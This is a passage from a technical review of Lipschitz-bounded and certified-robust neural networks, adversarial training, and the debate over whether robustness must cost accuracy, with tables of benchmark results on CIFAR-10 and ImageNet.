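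Orthogonal weight matrices avoid most of this looseness. They preserve the length of every vector, so each layer, and any stack of these layers, has a bound of exactly 1. The activation function can still make the bound loose. For example, ReLU turns both −1 and −2 into 0, which erases the difference between them. Designers therefore often use functions such as the absolute value, which has a slope of 1 or −1 everywhere except at zero.

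### Why ordinary attention has no bound

Standard attention multiplies queries by keys, so its sensitivity grows with the size of its inputs. Take three tokens that are single numbers, 0, r and −r, and let each token's query, key and value equal the token itself. The first token scores all three equally, so its output is their average, 0. If that token moves to a small number δ, its attention shifts towards r and away from −r, and its output moves by about

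δ(1 + 2r²)/3.

Attention therefore magnifies the change 67-fold when r = 10 and 6,667-fold when r = 100. No single K covers every r.

A bound does exist when the inputs stay within a fixed distance of zero, as *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) notes. *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026) instead redesigns the layer, giving a transformer with a bound of 1 with respect to the query token, however many other tokens there are.

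### Transformers with an enforced bound

Newhouse and colleagues changed several parts of the transformer so that they could calculate a bound for it:

- **Residual connections.** The usual x + φ(x) can double a change at every block even if φ has a bound of 1. They used a weighted average, (1 − 1/N)x + φ(x)/N, where N is the number of residual connections. This has a bound of 1 if φ does.
- **Attention.** They divided the attention scores by the length d of the query vectors instead of the usual √d. The bound is then 1 if the queries, keys and values have a typical entry of size 1 or less. If the typical entry is 16, it rises to 16² = 256.
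- **Normalisation.** They removed the normalisation layers, which can greatly magnify differences between very small vectors.

They then compared seven ways to control the weights during training. The table shows how applying each method once changes a matrix with singular values of 1.5, 1.2 and 0.3 when the intended limit is 1. For illustration, both kinds of decay have a strength of 1%, and the soft cap has a strength of 0.1.

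| Method | What it does | Singular values afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | Shrinks all of them slightly | 1.49, 1.19, 0.30 |
| Spectral weight decay | Shrinks the largest slightly | 1.49, 1.20, 0.30 |
| Spectral normalisation | Divides all of them by the largest | 1.00, 0.80, 0.20 |
| Stiefel projection | Moves all of them to 1 | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 |
| Spectral hammer | Sets the largest to 1 | 1.00, 1.20, 0.30 |
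| Spectral hard cap | Lowers those above 1 to about 1 | 1.00, 1.00, 0.30 |
| Spectral soft cap | Shrinks large ones much more than small ones | 1.32, 1.14, 0.30 |

The spectral soft cap replaces each singular value x with x − αx³, then replaces the result y with y + αy³. For small x, the two cubic terms nearly cancel, leaving a reduction of about 3α²x⁵. The cap therefore barely changes small singular values but substantially reduces large ones. Like Muon's polynomial, it needs only matrix multiplications.

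The soft cap can enforce a strict limit because a Muon step of size η raises a singular value by at most η. The method calculates the smallest α that undoes this growth for a singular value already at the limit. With a limit of 1 and a step of 0.01, α is 0.058, which brings a singular value of 1.01 back to 1 but lowers one of 0.5 by only 0.0003.

On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, only spectral normalisation and the two caps came within one percentage point of the accuracy of Muon with ordinary weight decay. The other methods came within four percentage points. The hammer failed to enforce its limit because several singular values can grow in the same step.

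#### Results on text

A transformer with 2 million parameters and a bound below 2 predicted the next character in Shakespeare's works with 60% accuracy, so a small transformer can learn this task under a tight bound. Its held-out loss was 1.29, compared with 1.47 for a larger public baseline without a bound. This comparison does not show that the constraint improved performance, because the baseline used a different optimiser and may have been poorly tuned.

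The result was very different for models with 145 million parameters trained on internet text. The activation column gives the largest single value inside the network.

| Model | Lipschitz bound | Training tokens | Accuracy | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained baseline | None | 0.7 billion | 39.4% | 148,480 |
| Spectral normalisation, limit 1 | 10 | 0.7 billion | 21.2% | 14 |
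| Spectral soft cap, limit 8 | 10¹¹⁰ | 0.7 billion | 36.5% | 292 |
| Spectral normalisation, limit 8 | 10¹³⁴ | 0.7 billion | 36.2% | 103 |
| Spectral normalisation, limit 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 2.8 billion | 39.5% | 160 |

Holding the bound at 10 reduced accuracy by nearly half. Matching the baseline required a bound of 10²⁶⁴ and four times as much training text. Across 24 residual connections, that bound corresponds to an average growth factor of 10¹¹ per connection. Looser weight limits allow larger activations, which raise the bound on attention in every later layer.

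A bound of 10²⁶⁴ is useless for certification, because the radius it guarantees is far smaller than the rounding error in the inputs. It is only an upper limit, so it doesn't show that the network is extremely sensitive. The largest activation on a batch of 393,000 tokens was 160, which suggests that the network operates far from the worst case.

Small activations are not evidence of robustness. The function sin(1000x) stays between −1 and 1 but changes very steeply. The constraint also may not explain the whole difference in activations, because another unconstrained transformer in the comparison peaked at 1,464. The clearest practical benefit was stability, since the modified transformer diverged without weight constraints and trained successfully with them.

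Even the bound of 10 would be hard to turn into a guarantee about text. It applies to changes in the vectors that represent tokens, and replacing one word with another can cause a large change in the vector.

#### A matched pair of image classifiers

Newhouse and colleagues tested robustness directly with two small networks that both classified about 45% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. The network trained with Muon and the soft cap had a bound of 15.2, while the one trained with AdamW and weight decay had a bound of 7,618.8. These bounds compare the root-mean-square sizes of output and input changes. Measured in Euclidean distance, which the certificates use, they are about 0.87 and 435.

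When an attacker altered 2,000 test images, the network with the lower bound stayed accurate under larger alterations. It was less confident on the original images, but its confidence fell more slowly. The comparison covered only one pair of networks, which also differed in their optimiser, so the bound may not account for the entire difference. Both networks were far less accurate than a good CIFAR-10 classifier.

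### Scaling up certified image classifiers

Earlier Lipschitz image classifiers were mostly small, partly because keeping their weights orthogonal took a lot of computation. Many used a formula that turns any matrix into an orthogonal one, which meant computing the formula and its gradient at every training step. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) instead updates the orthogonal matrices directly and scales the design to 2 billion parameters.

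Each update multiplies a weight matrix by a small rotation, exp(A) = I + A + A²/2 + …, where A is skew-symmetric (its transpose is −A). When the step is small, the first three terms are accurate enough. For a rotation by 0.03 radians in the plane, their sum stretches vectors by one part in 10 million. That error would grow to 0.1% over 10,000 steps, so after each pass through the data the method moves every matrix to the nearest orthogonal one.

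#### Shifts instead of convolutions

An image network also has to combine information from different positions. Hu and colleagues avoid attention because its sensitivity is hard to control. They also give a theorem that explains why an ordinary convolution is unsuitable. A filter applied to a single channel, with the image wrapping around at its edges, preserves all distances only if it has exactly one nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a filter only shifts the image and possibly reverses its sign.

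We can see why on a ring of positions, where the convolution's matrix consists of shifted copies of the filter. For the matrix to be orthogonal, these copies must be perpendicular to each other. If the filter has several nonzero entries, we can shift a copy so that its first nonzero entry lines up with the last nonzero entry of the original. If the ring is at least twice as long as the filter, no other nonzero entries line up, so the dot product of the two copies is the product of two nonzero numbers and they are not perpendicular.

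The theorem holds only when the image is larger than the filter. The filter (2/3, 2/3, −1/3) preserves all distances on a ring of three positions. The published proof derives its conclusion from two conditions, that the squares of the entries sum to 1 and that the entries sum to 1 or −1, and this filter satisfies both. The proof therefore has a gap, but the conclusion holds for small filters on ordinary images.

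LipNeXt's spatial shift module applies this result. It shifts a quarter of the channels by one pixel, a sixteenth in each of four directions, and leaves the rest in place. Orthogonal matrices mix the channels before and after the shift, and an activation function then takes the absolute value of three-quarters of them. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 85.0% with this design, 62.2% with no shifts and 79.0% with every channel shifted.

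#### Clean and certified accuracy

The table compares LipNeXt with BRONet, a strong design from 2025, and AOL, an older design that gives up accuracy on unaltered images for larger margins. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes, and Tiny-ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet. "Clean" means accuracy on unaltered images.

| Dataset | Model | Parameters | Clean | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
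|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | AOL | 136 million | 71.6% | 64.0% | 49.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | BRONet | 68 million | 81.6% | 70.6% | 42.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 64 million | 81.5% | 71.2% | 45.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 256 million | 85.0% | 73.2% | 43.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | BRONet | 68 million | 54.3% | 40.2% | 20.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | LipNeXt | 64 million | 53.3% | 41.3% | 21.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | LipNeXt | 256 million | 57.4% | 44.1% | 22.2% |
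| Tiny-ImageNet | BRONet | 75 million | 41.2% | 29.0% | 12.1% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | LipNeXt | 64 million | 42.5% | 32.0% | 15.2% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | LipNeXt | 256 million | 45.5% | 35.0% | 18.0% |

At similar sizes, LipNeXt beat BRONet at the smaller radius by 0.6 points on CIFAR-10, 1.1 on CIFAR-100 and 3.0 on Tiny-ImageNet. Much of its larger lead therefore comes from using more parameters. But its design makes using those parameters practical. On the same machine, a pass through ImageNet took 8.9 minutes for LipNeXt with 1 billion parameters and 10.5 minutes for BRONet with 86 million.

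For ImageNet, Hu and colleagues trained separate networks for a radius of 36/255 and a radius of 1. LiResNet is an earlier Lipschitz design.

| Model | Parameters | Clean, trained for 36/255 | Certified at 36/255 | Clean, trained for 1 | Certified at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | 45.6% | 35.0% | 18.8% | 14.2% |
| BRONet | 86 million | 49.3% | 37.6% | not reported | not reported |
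| BRONet, with generated images | 86 million | 52.3% | 40.7% | not reported | not reported |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | 55.9% | 40.3% | 40.2% | 21.1% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 57.0% | 41.2% | 41.0% | 22.4% |

Extra training images generated by another model helped the much smaller BRONet almost as much as scale helped LipNeXt, bringing BRONet within 0.5 points of the 2-billion-parameter LipNeXt's certified accuracy. LipNeXt still improved with size. In a test on 400 ImageNet classes, quadrupling its width, which multiplied its parameter count by 16, raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%.

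On CIFAR-10, further scaling raised clean accuracy but lowered certified accuracy until the researchers added generated images. With them, a 512-million-parameter LipNeXt reached 92.7% clean accuracy and 81.7% certified accuracy at 36/255. *LiST* (Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues, 2026) reports 92.95% clean accuracy for an ordinary ResNet-18, whose accuracy fell to 0.3% under attacks of radius 0.5. A certified network can therefore almost match the clean accuracy of a small ordinary one on this dataset, but doing so took far more parameters and extra data. On ImageNet, 57.0% is still far below ordinary classifiers, which passed 80% years ago.

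### Temperature and margin

The 2-billion-parameter LipNeXt was 57.0% accurate when trained for a small radius and 41.0% when trained for a large one. Both versions had the same architecture and Lipschitz bound, so the difference came from the training settings, which determine how strongly training favours large margins over correct answers.

A bound of 1 does not by itself prevent a network from classifying accurately. If a network has bound K, dividing all its scores by K gives a network with bound 1 that makes the same decisions. *Pay attention to your loss* (2021) uses this kind of argument to conclude that the loss function's parameters control the balance between accuracy and robustness.

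The usual classification loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. With two classes, a margin m in favour of the correct one and a scale s that multiplies the scores, the loss is

log(1 + e^(−sm)).

At s = 1, the loss gradient for an image that the network gets wrong by 0.2 is only 1.2 times as large as for one that it gets right by 0.2, so training favours larger margins on all images, including those already classified correctly. At s = 20, the gradient is 55 times as large for the wrong image, so training concentrates on correcting mistakes, and small margins are enough.

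Temperature normally means a number that divides the scores, so a high temperature corresponds to a small multiplier s and favours robustness. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of certifiable networks, follows this convention. But *LipSSD* (2026), which applies Lipschitz constraints to object detection, calls s itself the temperature, so there a high temperature favours accuracy.

#### Choosing the scale by calibration

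Chiron and colleagues trained the same Lipschitz version of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at several Lipschitz bounds L instead of varying the scale. The effect is the same because a network with bound L is L times a network with bound 1.

| Bound L | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack, radius 0.5 | Certified at 36/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.1% | 47.5% | 55.9% |
| 4 | 78.2% | 51.8% | 62.1% |
| 16 | 85.5% | 46.1% | 47.2% |
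| 32 | 86.7% | 41.9% | 30.8% |
| 128 | 88.6% | 32.8% | 0.8% |

Raising L from 1 to 4 improved all three measures, so an overly strict setting can reduce robustness as well as accuracy. Above 4, clean accuracy rose while robustness fell. At L = 128, the certificates covered almost no images even at the smaller radius, although attacks at the larger radius failed on a third of them. Attacks can miss the worst alteration, so they overestimate robustness, but the wide gap suggests that the certificates greatly underestimate it.

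The LiST method chooses the bound L automatically by making the network's confidence match its accuracy. After each pass through the training data, it finds the temperature T that would best calibrate the network on held-out images, then divides L by T. An overconfident network has T above 1, so the bound tightens. For example, with L = 40 and T = 1.25, the next bound is 32. On CIFAR-10, L settled at about 35, and starting values from 0.01 to 10 led to final values within 3% of each other.

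The resulting network had 86.6% clean accuracy and 34.5% certified accuracy, and its confidence differed from its accuracy by 0.8 percentage points on average. To get larger margins, a designer can subtract an offset from the correct class's score during training, so that the original score has to exceed the others by more. An offset of 3 reduced clean accuracy to 76.9% and raised certified accuracy to 63.1%, with little effect on calibration.

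Rescaling the scores after training can improve calibration but not robustness. It divides the margin and the bound by the same number, so the certified radius stays the same. The scale affects robustness only during training, when it changes what the network learns.

#### Certifying every pixel

*Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (Massena, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) applies the same approach to networks that label every pixel of an image. An attacker has to divide one alteration among all the pixels, so the certificate adds up the squares of the pixels' radii, starting with the smallest, until the total exceeds the square of the alteration's size. If three pixels have radii of 0.03, 0.04 and 0.12, an alteration of size 0.1 can change the labels of at most two, because 0.03² + 0.04² is below 0.1² and adding 0.12² takes the total above it.

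In the first experiment on Cityscapes, a set of street photographs, a Lipschitz network trained with a loss that favoured accuracy labelled 92.1% of pixels correctly, compared with 94.4% for an unconstrained version. The gap was larger for the average overlap between predicted and true regions, which gives every class equal weight. It fell from 64.6% without the constraint to 51.8% with it. The Lipschitz network's margins were also too small to certify anything useful.

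They therefore retrained the network with a scale of 20, which favoured larger margins. The retrained network had a certified pixel accuracy of 81.8% at radius 0.1 and 77.3% at radius 0.17. The guarantees for small objects were much weaker than these averages. For the "person" class, the overlap was 47.4% on unaltered images, but the certificate guaranteed only 3.8% at radius 0.1.

The main alternative is randomised smoothing, which averages a network's predictions over many noisy copies of an image and gives a guarantee that holds with high probability. With an unconstrained network, it certified 83.1% of pixels at radius 0.1 and 84.8% at radius 0.17, but took about a minute per image, compared with a tenth of a second for the Lipschitz network. In a separate test, the Lipschitz constraint slowed training by a factor of 2.4 with 30 images per batch but only 1.09 with 100, because keeping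 the weights orthogonal takes the same time regardless of batch size.

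## Whether robustness must cost accuracy

The certified networks of the previous section, including LipNeXt, usually lost some accuracy on unaltered images in exchange for a guarantee. Most robustness research instead trains networks on attacked images, which provides no guarantee. These networks also lose accuracy on unaltered images, and researchers disagree about whether the loss is unavoidable or a shortcoming of current training methods.

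### Adversarial training

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a network get it wrong. The usual rule limits the change to each pixel value separately. On CIFAR-10 the standard limit ε is 8/255, so an attacker may change each of an image's 3,072 brightness values by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. Robustness certificates commonly use a much tighter limit, a radius of 36/255 on the Euclidean length of the whole change. Changing every value by 8/255 gives a length of 1.74, about 12 times that radius.

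Such small changes matter because they add up. Suppose a classifier's score is a weighted sum of the 3,072 values, with every weight equal to 0.01 or −0.01. An attacker who moves each value by 8/255 in whichever direction reduces the score can lower it by 0.96. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, typically moving the score by only 0.02.

Adversarial training solves a min-max problem:

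minimise over θ the average of max L(f(x + δ), y), where the maximum is over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

Here y is the correct label and ‖δ‖∞ is the largest change to any single value. The inner problem looks for the worst alteration of each training image, and the outer problem adjusts the weights to lower the loss on it. Solving the inner problem exactly takes too long for a large network, so training approximates it with projected gradient descent (PGD):

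1. Start from a random alteration within the limit.
2. Move every pixel value by a small fixed amount in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Cut back any change that exceeds the limit, and repeat from step 2.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, use ten such steps of 2/255 each, and estimate that each training iteration takes nine times as much compute as an ordinary one.

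The result is a soft constraint that the network should classify every point in a small box around each training image correctly. AutoAttack, the standard test, combines four attacks. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the network still classifies correctly under these attacks. Like the attacks in the previous section, AutoAttack can overestimate robustness.

### TRADES

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split a network's error under attack into two parts. The natural error is the share of inputs that the network gets wrong without any attack. The boundary error is the share that it gets right but that lie close enough to the decision boundary for an attacker to push them across. Their method, TRADES, has a separate term for each:

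L(f(x), y) + β max KL(p(x′) ‖ p(x)).

Here p(x) is the list of class probabilities for the clean image, and x′ ranges over its permitted alterations. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) uses this form of the penalty. The second term does not contain the label, so it directly penalises any departure from invariance, meaning any change in the output, whether or not the original answer was right.

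In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) compared these methods on CIFAR-10 using a ten-step PGD attack. The last column gives the largest change in output they could find per unit change in input, averaged over test images.

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.8% | 0.0% | 426 |
| Adversarial training | 83.5% | 43.5% | 26 |
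| TRADES, β = 1 | 85.0% | 43.7% | 28 |
| TRADES, β = 3 | 85.6% | 46.6% | 22 |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 84.5% | 48.6% | 13 |

With β = 6, the natural error was 15.5% and the boundary error 35.9%. All the robust networks lost at least eight points of natural accuracy. But raising β from 1 to 3 improved both natural and robust accuracy, so β does not simply exchange one for the other.

### A task where the trade-off is unavoidable

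Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, construct a task in which no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature equals the label with probability p, say 0.95. There are also d weak features, each drawn from a Gaussian with mean ηy and variance 1, where η is small.

With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, a single weak feature is almost useless, but the average of all of them has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign matches the label 99.9% of the time. An attacker who may change each feature by 2η = 0.06 can shift the average from 0.03 to −0.03, and a classifier that relies on the average is then right only 0.1% of the time. The strong feature is ±1, so a change of 0.06 cannot change its sign. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is therefore 95% accurate with or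 without the attack.

No cleverer combination of features escapes the problem. Suppose the label is +1 and the strong feature agrees, which happens with probability p. After the attack, the weak features look as they normally do for the label −1. The altered input is now indistinguishable from an unaltered input with label −1 and a misleading strong feature, which happens with probability 1 − p. A classifier that answers +1 is right about the first and wrong about the second. Each error on ordinary inputs can therefore gain at most p/(1 − p) times as much accuracy under attack. A classifier with standard accuracy 1 − δ has

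robust accuracy ≤ δp/(1 − p),

provided that the attacker can change each feature by at least 2η.

For p = 0.95, the ratio p/(1 − p) is 19. A classifier with 99% standard accuracy (δ = 0.01) can therefore have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% can have at most 76%. At 95% standard accuracy the bound is 95%, which a classifier achieves by using only the strong feature. More data would not help, because the conflict comes from the distribution itself.

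Ordinary training also produces the fragile solution. Tsipras and colleagues prove this for a support vector machine, a standard linear classifier. Ordinary training gives it over 99% standard accuracy but under 1% robust accuracy, while adversarial training gives it p on both.

Zhang and colleagues give an even simpler example, a line divided into strips of width ε whose labels alternate. A perfect classifier exists, but its robust accuracy is zero because every point lies within ε of a point with the other label. A classifier that always gives the same answer has 50% standard and robust accuracy.

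In experiments with real images, Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training raised clean accuracy when there were few training examples but lowered it when they used the full datasets. The gain was clearest on handwritten digits and occurred because adversarial training worked as a regulariser.

### Whether real classes are far enough apart

Both constructed tasks contain inputs from different classes that lie very close together. Yang and colleagues checked whether real images do too. They measured how far each image is from the nearest image of a different class, with distance defined as the largest difference in any pixel value. If images from different classes are always more than 2ε apart, the permitted alterations cannot turn two of them into the same image.

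| Dataset | Smallest distance from test to training set | Smallest distance within the training set | Twice the usual limit (2ε) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.062 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.062 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.01 |

These figures leave out a handful of duplicates with conflicting labels and very noisy images. Every distance exceeds 2ε, usually by a wide margin.

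Yang and colleagues then prove that separated classes allow a classifier that is both perfectly accurate and robust. With two classes at least 2r apart, let

f(x) = (distance from x to the negative class − distance from x to the positive class)/2r.

On any positive example the second distance is zero and the first is at least 2r, so f is at least 1. Moving the input by a distance t changes each distance by at most t, so f has a Lipschitz bound of 1/r. Its certified radius is therefore at least r. For CIFAR-10, r would be about 0.106, more than three times the usual limit.

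This is a good reply to the claim that a trade-off is inevitable for any network, but it doesn't settle the question for real images. The theorem requires the distance to every image that could belong to a class, while the measurements cover only the images in a dataset, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge. This difference is serious because a dataset drawn from the task of Tsipras and colleagues would pass the same test, even though the trade-off in that task is unavoidable. With 10,000 weak features and 50,000 examples, any two examples with opposite labels would almost certainly differ by more than 4 in at least one feature, which is over 60 times the attacker's limit of 0.06.

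### Data, optimisation and network size

If a robust and accurate classifier does exist, poor generalisation is a large part of why training fails to find it. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network in the first table was large enough to fit its training set robustly. Under attack, it classified 93% of training images correctly, but only 44% of test images.

This suggests that more data or better regularisation should help. Yang and colleagues added dropout, which switches off random neurons during training. On SVHN, it raised the clean accuracy of TRADES with β = 3 from 91.9% to 94.1% and its accuracy under attack from 54.4% to 62.4%. An ordinarily trained network with dropout had 96.7% clean accuracy, so a smaller gap remained. On CIFAR-10 the gains were smaller, and dropout slightly reduced the robustness of plain adversarial training. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*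 (2024), which studies networks with a Lipschitz bound of 1, also concludes that the main difficulty is learning robust classifiers that generalise, and that the amount of training data is very important.

Network size also matters. On MNIST, TRADES with β = 6 reduced a small network's clean accuracy from 99.2% to 97.5%. A larger network lost no clean accuracy, scoring 99.6% on clean images and 98.7% under attack. For optimisation, Yang and colleagues cite theoretical evidence from one constructed problem, in which finding a robust and accurate classifier takes far more computation than finding an accurate one.

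### Small rotations and shifts

The trade-off can disappear altogether when the attacker may only rotate or shift the image. Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml (2019), in *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness*, prove this by sorting images into sets, each containing the slightly rotated or shifted versions of one image. Their theorem concerns the best functions for the whole distribution, as if data were unlimited, and has two main conditions:

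- The probabilities of the labels are the same for every version in a set. A slightly tilted 3 is still a 3.
- The network can represent every function that is constant on each set.

Under these conditions, any function with the lowest worst-case loss also has the lowest ordinary loss. If the data also include every version of each image, and different outputs always give different losses, the converse holds too, because every function with the lowest ordinary loss is then invariant.

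The proof relies on the sets not overlapping. The boxes around images in ordinary adversarial training do overlap, and a chain of them can connect an image of a cat to an image of a dog. A network whose output stayed exactly constant within the box around every possible image would have to give both images the same output.

Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml tested networks on rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to 3 pixels. They tried 775 combinations on each test image and scored the network on its worst result. During training, they tried ten random transformations of each image and trained on the most harmful one. The penalised version also applied the TRADES penalty to the difference between the outputs for the original and transformed images. The network with built-in symmetry was designed to handle shifts, mirror images and quarter turns.

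| Method | SVHN, original | SVHN, worst case | CIFAR-10, original | CIFAR-10, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 95.5% | 18.9% | 92.1% | 9.5% |
| Random rotations and shifts | 94.0% | 82.6% | 89.9% | 58.3% |
| Adversarial training | 96.0% | 90.4% | 91.8% | 71.2% |
| Adversarial training with penalty | 96.1% | 92.7% | 90.4% | 77.5% |
| Built-in symmetry | 96.1% | 25.1% | 93.4% | 16.9% |
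| Built-in symmetry, random rotations | 95.1% | 84.9% | 93.1% | 71.6% |

On SVHN, the penalty improved both measures. House numbers in photographs are often tilted, so invariance to small rotations is useful even without an attacker. On CIFAR-10, where images are mostly upright, the penalised network was 1.7 points less accurate on original images than the ordinary one. The theorem's first conclusion should hold for CIFAR-10 too, since tilting a picture of a dog slightly doesn't change its label. The drop in accuracy therefore probably comes from limited data, limited network size or imperfect optimisation. The black corners that rotation leaves in an image are another possible cause.

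Built-in symmetry alone gave little protection, because invariance to quarter turns does not imply invariance to a 20-degree turn. The penalty also helped with one random transformation per image instead of a search for the worst one, raising worst-case accuracy from 82.6% to 90.9% on SVHN and from 58.3% to 73.2% on CIFAR-10.

### Clean and robust accuracy in 2026

Making networks robust to ordinary pixel changes still reduces their accuracy, but by less than it used to. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks a CIFAR-10 network by Bartoldson and colleagues first, with 93.7% clean and 73.7% robust accuracy. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) also lists it first. A modified version called MeanSparse scored 75.3% under AutoAttack but 73.1% under a stronger attack. On CIFAR-100, RobustBench's top network has 75.2% clean and 42.7% robust accuracy.

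*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 robust networks from the leaderboard with ordinary ones. Where a figure was available for an ordinary network with exactly the same architecture, the robust network was less accurate on clean images by an average of 7.9 points on CIFAR-10, 14.0 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. These averages include networks from as early as 2018, so they overstate the loss of accuracy from the best current methods.

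The best robust CIFAR-10 network is about 2 percentage points less accurate than an ordinary network of the same family, for which Bunzel gives 96.0%. The gap would be larger if both had trained on the same data, because the robust network used 300 million additional images from a generative model.

On ImageNet, where the usual limit is 4/255, larger networks tend to have higher clean and robust accuracy. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) lists four strong robust classifiers, tested on 1,000 images. The smallest, with 45 million parameters, has 71.0% clean and 42.2% robust accuracy, and the best, with 197 million, has 79.7% and 62.3%. The networks also differ in architecture and training, so size may not explain the whole improvement.

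### Scaling laws and ambiguous images

Bartoldson and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks of 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million generated images and fitted the loss with

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E.

This is the formula from the studies of symmetry at scale, with N parameters and D training images, plus a constant E for the loss that remains however large N and D become. B and E also depend on the quality of the generated images. With good images, the best use of extra compute is to increase N and D at about the same rate. Earlier networks were too large for their data. With the same training compute, a network with 79 million parameters beat the previous record holder, which had more than three times as many, by about one point of robust accuracy.

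The fitted curves level off at a robust accuracy of about 90%, even with unlimited, perfect data. Getting close to that would take about 10³⁰ floating-point operations, compared with just over 10²¹ for the study's best network. An extrapolation over so many orders of magnitude is fragile, and it depends on keeping the same family of networks and training methods. It is still good evidence that closing the gap by scaling up current methods would take a very large amount of compute.

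Bartoldson and colleagues then checked whether people also mislabelled the images that their best network got wrong under attack, which were 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the research team labelled these altered images correctly about 64% of the time, roughly 25 percentage points less often than the originals. If they had labelled all the other images correctly, their overall accuracy would have been 90.5%, close to the predicted plateau.

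Using these labels and GPT-4's, the researchers judged that 727 of the altered images no longer clearly showed the original class. For 39% of those, the network and most of the people gave the same wrong answer. Without the 727 images, the network's robust accuracy rises to 79.5% and the human estimate to 96.5%. Three raters from one team are too few for a precise estimate, and the images are tiny, but the examples show that a change of 8/255 can make people call a picture of a horse something else.

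The nearest CIFAR-10 images from different classes are 0.21 apart, but an attacker can sometimes cross the boundary that people perceive with a change of only 0.03, which weakens the argument from separation. For such images, invariance throughout the box is the wrong constraint, and some loss of accuracy is unavoidable. Most altered images remain clear to people, so this can explain only part of the gap.

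Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, offer a geometric explanation for adversarial examples. They adjusted random noise until a network assigned it to a chosen class with over 90% confidence, then counted the directions in which such images vary substantially. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network the count was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, while for real images of one class it was about 10. If the images that a network confidently classifies as cats extend in almost every direction, some of them will lie close to any picture of a dog. Across 18 networks, those with lower counts were more robust, but even the most robust had counts far above that of real images. The correlation doesn't prove that reducing the count would make a network robust, but it suggests that training on small boxes around real images leaves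 most of the input space unconstrained.

### Readable gradients, transfer and human vision

The gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel shows which pixels most affect a network's decision. Tsipras and colleagues found that these gradients look like noise for ordinary networks but follow edges and other visible features for adversarially trained ones. When they changed an image along the gradient far beyond the usual limit, it began to look like a member of another class with an adversarially trained network, but only became noisier with an ordinary one. They attribute this to robust networks being unable to rely on the many weak features that people ignore. They describe these experiments as exploratory. Even a readable gradient covers only small changes around one image, so it doesn't explain how the network reaches its decision.

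Robust features may also be more useful for new tasks. Salman and colleagues found in *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2020) that robust networks often outperformed ordinary ones after fine-tuning on other image datasets, although they were less accurate on ImageNet. Clean accuracy on the original task can therefore be a poor measure of how much capability a network loses through adversarial training.

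Some evidence suggests that robust networks respond to images more as people do. Reznik and colleagues cite experiments in which images optimised on robust networks influenced people's judgements and the activity of neurons in monkeys. In earlier tests with digits and CIFAR-10, when a robust and an ordinary network classified an image differently, people tended to agree with the robust one.

Reznik and colleagues tested the limits of this similarity with four robust ImageNet classifiers. They searched the inputs of an image generator for pictures that two of the classifiers confidently put in different classes. Sixty people then chose between the two classes for 1,008 such images, with ten judgements per image. Each classifier matched individual participants' choices 49% to 51% of the time on the images designed to make it disagree with another. The majority choice of the other participants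 matched an individual's choice 85% to 87% of the time.

The average had to be 50%, because exactly one of the two classifiers agreed with whichever class a person chose. Only the differences between the four classifiers are informative, and none was clearly closer to human judgement than the others. Stronger evidence comes from 17 other robust classifiers that weren't used to make the images. They agreed with people 67% of the time on average, while people agreed with each other 81% of the time.

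## Forcing most weights to zero to make a network readable

Adversarial training makes a network's gradients easier to read, while constraining its weights may also let a person follow the calculation itself. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models at OpenAI with up to 99.9% of their weights equal to zero. They then looked for circuits, small parts of a network that carry out a particular behaviour.

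### Superposition

Almost every weight in an ordinary dense network is nonzero. Each neuron takes input from thousands of others, so tracing a decision backwards soon leads to the whole network. The neurons are also hard to label, because most respond to several unrelated things.

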